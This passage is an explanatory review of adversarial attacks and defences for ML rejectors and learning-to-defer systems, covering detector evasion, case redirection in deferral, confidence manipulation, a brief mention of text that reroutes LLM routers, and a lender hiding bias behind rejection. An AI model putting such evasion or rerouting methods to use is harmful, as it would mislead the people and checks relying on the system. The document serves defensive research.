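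Doctored X-rays may be hard for a rejector to catch because attackers design them to be close to ordinary ones. Rejecting one still seems easier than diagnosing it correctly, since the rejector only has to detect that something is wrong, not recover the diagnosis that the attacker has obscured. But a novelty filter that compares pixels will probably not flag the image. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and concluded that such inputs are much harder to detect than researchers had thought. Many of the detectors missed them even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

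Research on detectors developed largely separately from research on rejectors. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) summarised 380 papers and cited only three that adapt rejectors to robustness. That count is a little low, since *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) lists several others from the same period, including a 2019 method by Laidlaw and Feizi that learns a classifier together with the region where it should abstain. The three papers cited in the survey take quite different approaches.

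### Training both parts against the same attack

*ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) starts from Cortes and colleagues' loss for training a predictor and a rejector together, with a rejection cost of c. For each training image, the method searches for the change within the radius that makes this loss largest, then adjusts the predictor and rejector to reduce it. Since an accepted error adds more to the loss than a rejection, the worst change makes the answer wrong and raises the rejector's score so that the system accepts it.

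The main version uses a separate rejector, as in Cortes and colleagues' method. Kato and colleagues also applied the idea to SelectiveNet, an integrated design.

Their experiment compared the standard method with adversarial training on a small dataset of credit applications, with c = 0.2. The standard method rejected 19% of unaltered cases, but when an attacker could change each measurement by up to 0.01, it rejected none and got 49% wrong. Under the same attack, the adversarially trained predictor and rejector still rejected 15% of cases, and their average loss stayed at 0.13. This protection extended somewhat beyond their training, which used changes of only 0.001. When changes could reach 0.1, they also failed, rejecting nothing and getting 55% of cases wrong.

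The rejector contributed less with neural networks, which had to tell aeroplanes from everything else in CIFAR-10. At a radius of 8/255, adversarial training cut the error from 32.7% to 16.7%. The share of rejected images only went from 4.1% to 3.8%, so nearly all the improvement must have come from better predictions. An error of 16.7% is still high if the test kept CIFAR-10's proportions, since always answering "not an aeroplane" would be wrong on only 10% of images.

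Pang and colleagues later tested ATRO on all ten classes, with a threshold that rejected at most 5% of correct answers. At the same radius, ATRO correctly classified 36% of the altered images it accepted, compared with 57% for an adversarially trained network with a plain confidence threshold.

### Teaching the predictor to lose confidence

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to classify an image correctly and confidently after any change up to a set size. It doesn't train the network on larger changes, and attackers can often find confident errors just past that limit. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (CCAT; Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) instead teaches the network to become less confident as the change grows, until it gives every class the same probability. The hope is that the network will stay unconfident on even larger changes, so that a confidence threshold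 can reject those images.

For a change of size d and a radius ε, the training target is a mixture of the true answer, with weight λ, and equal probabilities for all classes, with weight 1 − λ:

**λ = (1 − d/ε)<sup>10</sup>**, or 0 if d exceeds ε

With two diagnoses and a radius of eight brightness levels, the target for the true diagnosis is 1.00 on the unaltered X-ray, 0.63 after a change of one level, 0.53 after two and 0.50 after four. Half of each training batch is unaltered so that the network still learns the right answers. For the other half, the training procedure searches for the change that gives a wrong diagnosis the highest confidence, since low-confidence errors will be rejected anyway.

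The dependent rejector is a plain confidence threshold, which Stutz and colleagues set to reject at most 1% of correctly classified, unaltered images. The next table gives percentage error rates among the images that an attacker can get past the threshold. Both networks were trained only on changes of up to 3% of the brightness range per pixel.

| What the attacker may change | House numbers, adversarial training | House numbers, CCAT | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
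|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel by up to 3% | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| Each pixel by up to 6% | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| All pixels, within a Euclidean limit | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Only a border three pixels wide | 33.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |

CCAT's advantage is largest on kinds of change that neither network had trained on. On CIFAR-10, it was slightly worse than adversarial training at the radius used in training, and useless at twice that radius. But it reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs less: without rejection, its CIFAR-10 error was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training and 8.3% for a network with no defence. One reason is that two images of different classes can lie within the training radius of each other. Adversarial training then trains the network to give contradictory confident answers, while CCAT trains it to have low confidence between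 the two images.

### Correcting the confidence afterwards

Pang and colleagues leave the predictor's adversarial training as it is and learn a correction to its confidence. Their target is the probability that the predictor gives to the true class, the same quantity that ConfidNet learns to predict. Suppose an attacker has altered a healthy patient's X-ray so that the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9. The true class then has only 0.1. A small additional network reads the predictor's features and outputs a factor between 0 and 1, and the rectified confidence is

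**rectified confidence = highest class probability × factor**

The ideal factor is 1 when the answer is right. In the example it is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, which lowers the rectified confidence to 0.1. The rejector is dependent and trains together with the predictor.

The factor doesn't have to be exact. If it is off by at most 0.2, a correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 gets a rectified confidence of at least 0.72, and a wrong answer with the same confidence gets at most 0.28. Pang and colleagues prove that a cut-off of one half separates right from wrong answers perfectly whenever the factor's error is at most t and the confidence exceeds 1/(2 − 2t), which is 0.625 when t is 0.2. But nobody can check the factor's error on a new image without knowing the true answer, and an attacker can look for images where the error is large.

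In practice, the gains were small. The threshold again rejected at most 5% of correct answers. At a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on accepted images rose from 57.3% with plain confidence to 58.2% with rectified confidence. Adding the correction to CCAT raised accuracy from 51.7% to 53.9%. In a similar test, a rejector given the true-class probability reached 88.8%, so the learned factor achieves only a small part of the gain that a perfect one would.

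### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a result that may explain why progress is so slow: any detector that works at radius e can be turned into a classifier that works at radius e/2. A detector works at radius e if it gives the right answer on the unaltered image and either rejects or correctly answers every altered version within e.

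Suppose a hospital has such a detector for changes of up to eight brightness levels and receives an X-ray that someone has altered by up to four levels.

1. Run the detector on the image. If it gives an answer, use it.
2. If it rejects, search all images within four levels of this one for any image that the detector accepts.
3. Use the detector's answer on that image.

The search always finds an image the detector accepts, because the detector accepts the original X-ray, which is within four levels of the altered image. Any image the search finds is also within four levels of the altered image, so it is at most eight from the original. The detector never accepts a wrong answer within eight levels of the original, so the classifier's answer for the image found is right.

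Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message.

The argument also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at e/2 can be turned into a detector that rejects any image if some other image within e/2 of it gets a different answer. Suppose this detector accepted a wrong answer on an image altered by e. Every image within e/2 of the altered one would then get the same wrong answer, including the one halfway back to the original. But that halfway image is within e/2 of the original, where the classifier is always right, so the detector must reject the altered image. However, it also rejects unaltered images that lie too close to the boundary between classes.

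Tramèr's classifier is impractical because it has to search every possible change to an image, which is far too slow with a neural network. But he doubts that a slow classifier could be much more robust than a fast one. Adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy on altered versions of the CIFAR-10 training images, but it then fails on altered versions of new images. The obstacle therefore seems to be a lack of data, and his construction needs no more data than the detector it starts from.

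Researchers can therefore check a claim about a detector against what is known about classifiers at half the radius. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far better than any that existed in 2022. One detector from 2019 reported 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at a radius of 1.45, where the best real classifier had 30%. Another paper reported success on handwritten digits at a radius larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of a different class, so an attacker could replace an image of a 4 with an image of a 9.

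Robustness figures backed by a mathematical proof fit the theory closely. The best provable classifier was 39% accurate at a radius of 4/255, and a provable detector was 37% accurate at 8/255. This suggests that allowing rejection only roughly doubles the radius a defence can handle. The theoretical result holds for any measure of change that behaves like a distance, so it doesn't cover attacks such as a sticker placed somewhere on the image. It also concerns only single images. Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee covers arbitrary new inputs without setting a radius, but it needs a whole sample of them.

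### Testing with an attacker who knows the rejector

Most of the 12 implausible results had the same cause. The researchers generated images that fooled the predictor, then counted how many the detector caught. An attacker who knows about the detector would look for images that fool both, so this count is a poor guide to how many wrong answers a determined attacker could get accepted.

Stutz and colleagues tested against attackers who knew about the confidence threshold and looked for confident errors. They counted an image as lost if any one of many attempts succeeded. On house numbers, the best single attempt against CCAT gave an error rate of 23.6%, while 84 attempts together gave 39.1%. For ordinary adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Testing with only the best single attempt would therefore have understated the error rate by 15.5 percentage points for CCAT and 3.9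 for ordinary adversarial training.

Even so, CCAT did worse when other researchers used stronger attacks. Chen and colleagues tested it on the same handwritten digits, at the same radius and with the same 1% limit on rejecting correct answers. The failure rate was 16.8%, compared with 7.4% in the original paper. They also count rejecting an unaltered digit as a failure, but that can explain only a percentage point or two of the difference. Pang and colleagues had already found that, on CIFAR-10, just replacing one attack on the predictor with another reduced CCAT's accuracy on accepted images from 52% to 34%.

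Rectified confidence resisted informed attackers in its inventors' own tests, where fooling both the predictor and the rejector took changes about 2.6 times as large as fooling the predictor alone. But the rejector counted as fooled only if the altered image scored above the median training image, a threshold that would reject half of ordinary cases. In Chen and colleagues' tests, which used a more realistic threshold, rectified confidence did no better than plain confidence, failing on 51.2% of CIFAR-10 images compared with 50.0%.

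### Rejecting an image that has barely changed

All the measures so far count rejecting an altered image as a success, however small the change. Chen and colleagues object that rejection can cause problems. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign that it could have read, a person may have to take over. On handwritten digits, CCAT rejected fewer than 2% of unaltered images and looked strong against changes of up to 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Yet for 99.3% of the digits, some change of at most 0.02 made it reject. This is because CCAT trains the network to lose most of its confidence after very small changes.

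Their alternative is a stratified measure, in which the cost of a rejection depends on the size of the change. Rejecting an unaltered image costs as much as an error, and the cost falls or stays the same as the change grows. The attacker picks whichever change within the radius does the most harm. The next table applies this measure to 100 invented X-rays with a radius of eight levels. In the middle cost column, a rejection's cost falls steadily from 1 for an unaltered image to 0 at the full radius.

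| X-rays | Worst the attacker can do | Cost if rejecting altered images is free | Cost if it falls with the change | Cost if rejection is always an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Get a wrong answer accepted | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | Cause a rejection with a change of one level | 0 | 35 | 40 |
| 30 | Cause a rejection, but only with four levels or more | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| 20 | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
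| Total | | 10 | 60 | 80 |

The same system fails on 10%, 60% or 80% of images, depending on how heavily rejections are penalized. Since that penalty varies between applications, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve. At each point on the curve, an image counts as a failure if the attacker can get a wrong answer accepted anywhere within the radius, or can cause a rejection using at most a given fraction of the radius. A hospital can then calculate its own loss from the curve.

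They also propose a defence called consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), which resembles Tramèr's conversion of a classifier into a detector. CPR takes a finished, adversarially trained predictor and rejects an image if a small further change would alter the predictor's answer.

1. Record the predictor's answer.
2. Search within a small distance for the change that most weakens this answer.
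3. Reject the image if the answer is different there. Otherwise, use the original answer.

Suppose every X-ray is at least six levels from the model's decision boundary, where its classification changes, and the system rejects any image within two levels of that boundary. A change of less than four levels leaves the X-ray more than two levels from the boundary, so the system still answers correctly. A change of four to eight levels may cause a rejection but not an error, because it can push the X-ray at most two levels past the boundary, where the system rejects it.

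CPR is a dependent rejector because it reruns the predictor on altered copies of the input. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues chose the search distance so that CPR rejected about 5% of correctly classified, unaltered images. This distance was about 1.4 brightness levels, compared with the four that Tramèr's construction would use at a radius of 8/255.

The table gives failure rates in percent against attackers who knew each rejector. "Free" counts rejections as failures only for unaltered images. "Strict" also counts rejections of images changed by up to 5% of the radius.

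| Method | Digits, free | Digits, strict | CIFAR-10, free | CIFAR-10, strict | CIFAR-10, double radius, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 8.4 | 8.5 | 50.0 | 50.1 | 89.5 |
| CCAT | 16.8 | 92.6 | 72.3 | 100.0 | 91.2 |
| Rectified confidence | 8.8 | 8.8 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 88.7 |
| CPR with the same adversarial training | 3.9 | 3.9 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 82.9 |

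The stricter count hardly changes the results for three of the methods, but CCAT does very badly under it. On CIFAR-10, the stricter count somewhat overstates the practical danger, because 5% of the radius is less than half a brightness level, and saving the picture in an ordinary image file would erase such a change. On the digits, 5% of the radius is nearly four levels, and a change of that size would remain after saving.

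CPR has the best result in every column, and its results pass Tramèr's check. An accuracy of 57% at 8/255 implies a classifier with 57% at 4/255, where the best existing classifier had already reached about 79%. CPR does worse when the penalty for rejecting larger changes is high. On the digits, with a penalty that falls more gradually as the changes grow, its loss was 13.3%, compared with 9.7% for the plain confidence threshold. CPR also needs about ten extra forward and backward passes for each photograph.

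The choice of attack mattered for CPR as well. On CIFAR-10, a strong standard attack not designed for the rejector reduced CPR's accuracy to 60.7%, and the best single attack designed for CPR reduced it to 57.4%. On house numbers, with a different form of adversarial training, the figures were 71.1% and 62.9%. Causing a rejection is easier for an attacker than getting a wrong answer accepted. Using the full radius, an attacker could cause either a rejection or an accepted wrong answer on at least 88% of the digits, but wrong answers were accepted on fewer than 4%.

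## Can an attacker make the rejector send a case to the wrong place?

An attacker can redirect cases in a deferral system by changing inputs in ways that people would barely notice. In one experiment, such changes cut a system's accuracy from 72.8% to 17.2% by altering only who answered each case, not the answers the model and the experts gave. Training the rejector to resist these attacks recovers much of the loss, but lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs and takes far more computation.

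### Three harms particular to deferral

The attacker may keep a case away from a reliable human. On images like X-ray D, the radiologist is wrong 3% of the time and the model 15%, so redirecting the image to the model makes an error five times as likely. The change to the image is so small that the radiologist would probably read the doctored version as well as the original, so bypassing the radiologist removes one of the best safeguards against doctored images.

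If there are several experts, the attacker may instead send the case to a weak one. An attacker can also redirect cases for money. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has a private arrangement with one expert in a system that pays for each case. The attacker then profits from every redirected case, even if the expert answers them all correctly.

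The third harm is a flood of needless referrals. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) lists inflated costs and overloaded human experts among the aims of such attacks. Suppose the hospital's radiologists have time for only the 200 images that the system normally defers each day. If someone doctors 100 of the other 800 so that the system defers them too, and the radiologists take all 300 in random order, about 67 of the 200 that need a human will have to wait. A fixed limit on referrals would not solve the problem, because doctored images could use up the limit and leave the model to answer images that need a human.

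A hospital can detect some of these attacks by counting where cases go. A flood raises the referral rate, and a scheme to enrich one expert raises that expert's share of cases. If an expert normally receives about 50 of 1,000 cases, receiving 70 would be nearly three standard deviations above the average. But an attacker who swaps equal numbers of cases between the model and the radiologist leaves the counts unchanged.

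### Attacks on a fixed model and its experts

Montreuil and colleagues attacked a standard two-stage system, in which a separate rejector chooses between a fixed model and fixed experts. The task was to sort photographs from the CIFAR-100 dataset into 100 classes. Three simulated experts were right 94% of the time on the classes they knew and guessed on the others. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels.

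In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to send each image to an option that will get it wrong. The attack reduced accuracy to 17.2%. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to send every image to one chosen option. The next table gives the results in percent, including those for SARD, the researchers' robust training method.

| Target | Target's accuracy on all images | Ordinary rejector under attack | SARD under attack |
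|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 61.0 | 61.1 | 64.8 |
| Expert 1, knows 58 classes | 53.9 | 54.4 | 62.4 |
| Expert 2, knows 47 classes | 45.1 | 45.4 | 62.1 |
| Expert 3, knows 5 classes | 5.8 | 13.4 | 64.8 |

With the ordinary rejector, the system was almost exactly as accurate as the target in the first three rows, which suggests that the rejector sent nearly every image to the target. With SARD, the choice of target made little difference.

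SARD also kept 49.8% accuracy under the untargeted attack, but it scored only 67.0% on unaltered images, compared with 72.8% for the ordinary rejector. Under untargeted attacks, the ordinary rejector is the most accurate option when an attacker alters fewer than about 15% of images, and SARD is the most accurate between 15% and 35%. Above 35%, it is more accurate to let the model answer everything, which gives 61.0%.

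That last figure depends on the assumption that the doctored image affects only the rejector, while the model and the experts answer as if they had received the original. The researchers argue that engineers can make each model robust separately, before training the rejector. In practice, a doctored image would often reach the model too, so the model's accuracy under attack could be well below 61.0%.

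In other respects, the test was harsher than most real attacks would be. Both attacks had full access to the rejector, and the untargeted one also used the correct answer for each image and the answers the model and every expert would give. A targeted attack doesn't need those answers, only a choice of destination, so it is the more realistic threat for a hospital. Neither attack shows how much damage an outsider could do without access to the rejector.

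The same pattern appeared in a test on finding objects in photographs, where the experts were neural networks trained only on animals or only on vehicles. Under an untargeted attack, the ordinary system's precision score fell from 44.4 to 9.7, while SARD's fell from 43.9 to 39.0. The main model scored 39.5 alone, so SARD under attack did about as well as the model without experts. In a test on predicting house prices, an untargeted attack raised the ordinary system's typical error from 0.17 to 0.29, and an attack that steered cases to an expert trained only on data from Northern California raised it to 0.41. SARD's error never exceeded 0.18.

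### The robust loss, term by term

The ordinary two-stage loss rewards the rejector for choosing cheap options. SARD, short for smooth adversarial regularized deferral, adds a penalty if small changes to the input can alter the scores behind that choice. In the version used in the experiments, the loss for each training example is

**Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>j</sub> · [−log s<sub>j</sub> + ν · (largest change in option j's leads)]**

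with one term for each option j, whether the model or an expert.

- **w<sub>j</sub>** is the total cost of all the other options. If the others are expensive, option j gets a large weight.
- **−log s<sub>j</sub>** is the ordinary loss, where s<sub>j</sub> is option j's share after a softmax. The method first divides all scores by a constant ρ, which was 1 in the CIFAR-100 experiment.
- **The largest change in option j's leads** measures instability. A lead is option j's score minus another option's score. During training, the method searches within the allowed radius for the altered input that changes these leads the most.
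- **ν** sets the importance of stability. It was 0.01 in the CIFAR-100 experiment.

The complete objective averages this loss over the training data and adds a small penalty on the size of the network's parameters.

X-ray D shows how the instability penalty can change the result. The model's expected cost is 0.15 and the radiologist's is 0.08, including the consultation cost, so the weight is 0.08 for choosing the model and 0.15 for choosing the radiologist. The table compares two invented rejectors on this image.

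| | Rejector 1 | Rejector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's lead on the original image | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Largest change an attacker can cause | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Radiologist's lead after the worst attack | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary loss | 0.1486 | 0.1500 |
| Instability penalty | 0.0023 | 0.0007 |
| Total | 0.1509 | 0.1507 |

Ordinary training favors Rejector 1 because its lead is closer to the ideal value of 0.63, but an attacker can make it send the image to the model. SARD favors Rejector 2, which has a smaller lead but sends the image to the radiologist whatever the attacker does within the radius. Trading larger leads for stability may also partly explain SARD's lower accuracy on unaltered images.

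### What the consistency guarantee covers

Montreuil and colleagues prove a consistency guarantee for a robust deferral loss. With unrestricted models and the logarithmic version of the loss, it is

**excess robust loss ≤ excess cost of the model + 0.69 × excess surrogate loss**

where "excess" means the amount above the lowest possible value. If the model's cost is within 0.02 of its minimum and the surrogate loss is within 0.05 of its own, the robust loss is within about 0.055 of its minimum. Training therefore moves towards the most robust rejector available. The guarantee doesn't promise that this rejector will be accurate under attack, since even the best one may do badly.

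The theorem also applies to a different surrogate from the one SARD minimises. The theorem's surrogate is hard to minimise because it is not convex, so SARD uses a smooth upper bound on it instead. The corresponding result for SARD compares this upper bound with the minimum of the original surrogate. Because the upper bound is larger, a difference can remain even after perfect training, and the result then no longer ensures the best decisions. Training also only approximates the search for the worst change, using a limited number of steps.

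The robust loss can exaggerate the harm. It is the penalty for the chosen destination if the attacker can't change that destination, but the sum of the penalties for all the options if the attacker can change it at all. Suppose the model and two experts are right about an image, a third expert is wrong, and an attacker can only move the image between the first two experts. The patient gets the right diagnosis either way, but the robust loss is 1 because it includes the third expert's error. A rejector trained on this loss may therefore give up some accuracy to prevent harmless changes of destination.

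### When one network predicts and defers

*Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that train prediction and deferral together. For classification, a single network has one output for each class and one for each expert. A doctored image can therefore change the diagnosis as well as the destination, which gives an attacker more ways to do harm. If the model should handle an image, an attacker might make it give the wrong diagnosis or send the image to an unsuitable expert.

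The researchers tested an ordinary one-stage system and their robust version on CIFAR-10 and on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images with seven diagnoses. The experts were neural networks for CIFAR-10 and simulated for DermaMNIST. The table gives system accuracy in percent. In the last row, the attacker tried to force a randomly chosen outcome, either a class or an expert.

| | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, robust | Skin images, ordinary | Skin images, robust |
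|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 82.7 | 75.6 | 83.4 | 81.8 |
| Untargeted attack | 27.5 | 52.0 | 30.8 | 71.1 |
| Random outcome forced | 19.8 | 68.7 | 27.1 | 80.7 |

On skin images, robust training lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points on unaltered images and raised it by 40 points under an untargeted attack. It would be worthwhile if such attacks affected more than about 4% of images, whereas the threshold on CIFAR-10 is about 22%. However, one of the simulated skin experts was right on 71.7% of all images, and the attack didn't affect the experts' answers. Sending every image to that expert would therefore have been slightly more accurate under the untargeted attack than using the robust system.

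The robust loss again has an ordinary term and an instability penalty for each option, but the options now include every class as well as every expert. Its target is a somewhat less pessimistic loss, which adds up the costs of only those outcomes that an attacker could cause. In the example with two interchangeable experts, this loss would be zero. It can still exceed the real harm. If an attacker could cause either of two wrong diagnoses, the loss would be 2, although the patient would get only one.

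For regression, the system trains a predictor and a rejector together as two separate functions. The robust loss replaces the predictor's error with the largest error an attacker could cause within the radius. In a test on predicting crime rates, the ordinary system's error was 10.0 on unaltered data, 18.1 under an untargeted attack and 56.7 under a targeted one. The robust system's error was 12.1 on unaltered data, which is 21% higher, but it stayed at 12.1 under the untargeted attack and rose to 19.7 under the targeted one.

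As in the two-stage study, Montreuil and colleagues prove consistency for a surrogate that is hard to minimise, then train on a smooth upper bound. They describe the consistency theorem as motivation for using that bound.

### What the experiments leave open

Neither study tested human experts. A radiologist might notice something odd about a doctored image or be misled by it, and would tire if an attacker sent hundreds more. The fixed or simulated experts stayed equally accurate however many cases they received. The CIFAR-100 experiment also set no penalty for consulting them, so needless referrals to an accurate expert did not count as harm. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about flooding experts with cases, which may be the easiest harm to cause because the attacker doesn't need to know who would answer correctly.

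The figures for the robust systems may also be too high, because both studies measured robustness with the same standard kind of attack they used in training. Defences against ordinary adversarial inputs have often done worse when other researchers tried stronger attacks, as happened with confidence-calibrated adversarial training.

The one-stage study compared its method only with an undefended system. Montreuil and colleagues considered adapting ordinary adversarial training to deferral to be outside the study's scope, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires a loss designed for deferral. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier had already reached 53.6% accuracy under attack at the same radius, and 82.7% on unaltered images, without any experts. The two experiments used different networks, so the figures don't show which method is better.

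Both studies also concentrated on separate and integrated rejectors, and neither tested dependent ones, such as those that compare the model's confidence with an estimate of the human's accuracy.

### The cost of robust training

Robust training is slow because it searches for a worst change for every option on every training example. With A options and T search steps, each example needs

**1 + A × T**

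forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training. A one-stage system with ten classes and three experts has 13 options. With ten search steps, it needs 131 passes per example, so a training run that normally takes an hour would take more than five days. Adversarial training that searched for only one worst change per example would need 11 passes. Without a direct comparison, it's unclear whether the other 120 are worthwhile.

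In a one-stage system, the number of passes also grows with the number of classes. For CIFAR-100's 100 classes and three experts, ten steps would take 1,031 passes. The hospital's system has only two diagnoses and one radiologist, so it would need 31. In a two-stage system, the number of classes doesn't matter because the rejector only chooses between the model and the experts. SARD's CIFAR-100 experiment had four options and 40 steps, which took 161 passes per example. It also went through the training data 1,500 times, compared with 500 for the ordinary rejector, so it needed about 480 times as many passes in total.

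Montreuil and colleagues call the extra computation needed for training modest on current hardware, which is plausible for the small networks they used. That extra computation would be harder to accept for a large model, especially if the hospital had to retrain the rejector whenever its radiologists changed. Running the trained robust rejector takes no longer than running an ordinary one with the same network.

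### Attacks on confidence alone

An attacker can also interfere with a dependent rejector without changing any predictions. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) showed in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* that small changes to images can raise a network's confidence in its wrong answers and lower its confidence in its right ones.

Suppose the hospital's model is right on 900 of 1,000 X-rays, and its threshold normally accepts 800 answers, 24 of them wrong. If an attack put all 100 errors among the 800 most confident answers, the error rate on accepted images would rise from 3% to 12.5%. Overall accuracy would still be 90%, and coverage would not change if the hospital always accepted the top 800. To discover the problem, the hospital would have to check the accuracy of accepted answers separately.

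Routers that choose between language models are vulnerable too. Shafran and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, found that adding text to a question can make a router send that question to the more expensive model, whether or not the question needs it.

### When the owner misuses rejection

The owner of a system can also misuse its rejector. Suppose a lender uses a model to predict whether applicants will repay a loan. If the model's confidence is below 0.8, the lender makes no offer and refers the applicant to a slow manual review. If the lender wanted to avoid customers from one district, it could train the model to give low confidence for them, even when its predictions are right. Many of these applicants would give up, and the lender could claim that it referred them out of caution.

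Rabanser and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, showed that this is practical by lowering a model's confidence in a chosen region of inputs while keeping its predictions accurate. They propose checking a reference dataset for the resulting mismatch between confidence and accuracy. If the model gives 200 applicants from the district a confidence of 0.6, it should be right about 120 times. If it is right 180 times, its confidence is far too low, which is the reverse of the problem with the unfamiliar scanner.

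A dishonest lender could pass such a test by giving the auditor invented confidence scores. The audit therefore also requires the lender to prove that the scores come from the model it actually uses. The lender does this with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data in it, so it can keep the model secret.

The audit needs enough reference cases from the affected group. If the district accounts for 2% of applicants, a gap of 0.3 between confidence and accuracy adds only 0.006 to the average calibration error over all applicants. An auditor who looked only at that average could easily miss the gap.

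Calibration tests also can't detect every kind of selective refusal. A lender that collected almost no data on the district could end up with a model that is unsure about it. The model's confidence and accuracy would both be low, so the test would find nothing wrong. The lender could also leave the model unchanged and require a confidence of 0.95 for applicants in that district. To catch these practices, an auditor would have to compare rejection rates between groups and examine the thresholds and training data as well as the confidence scores.
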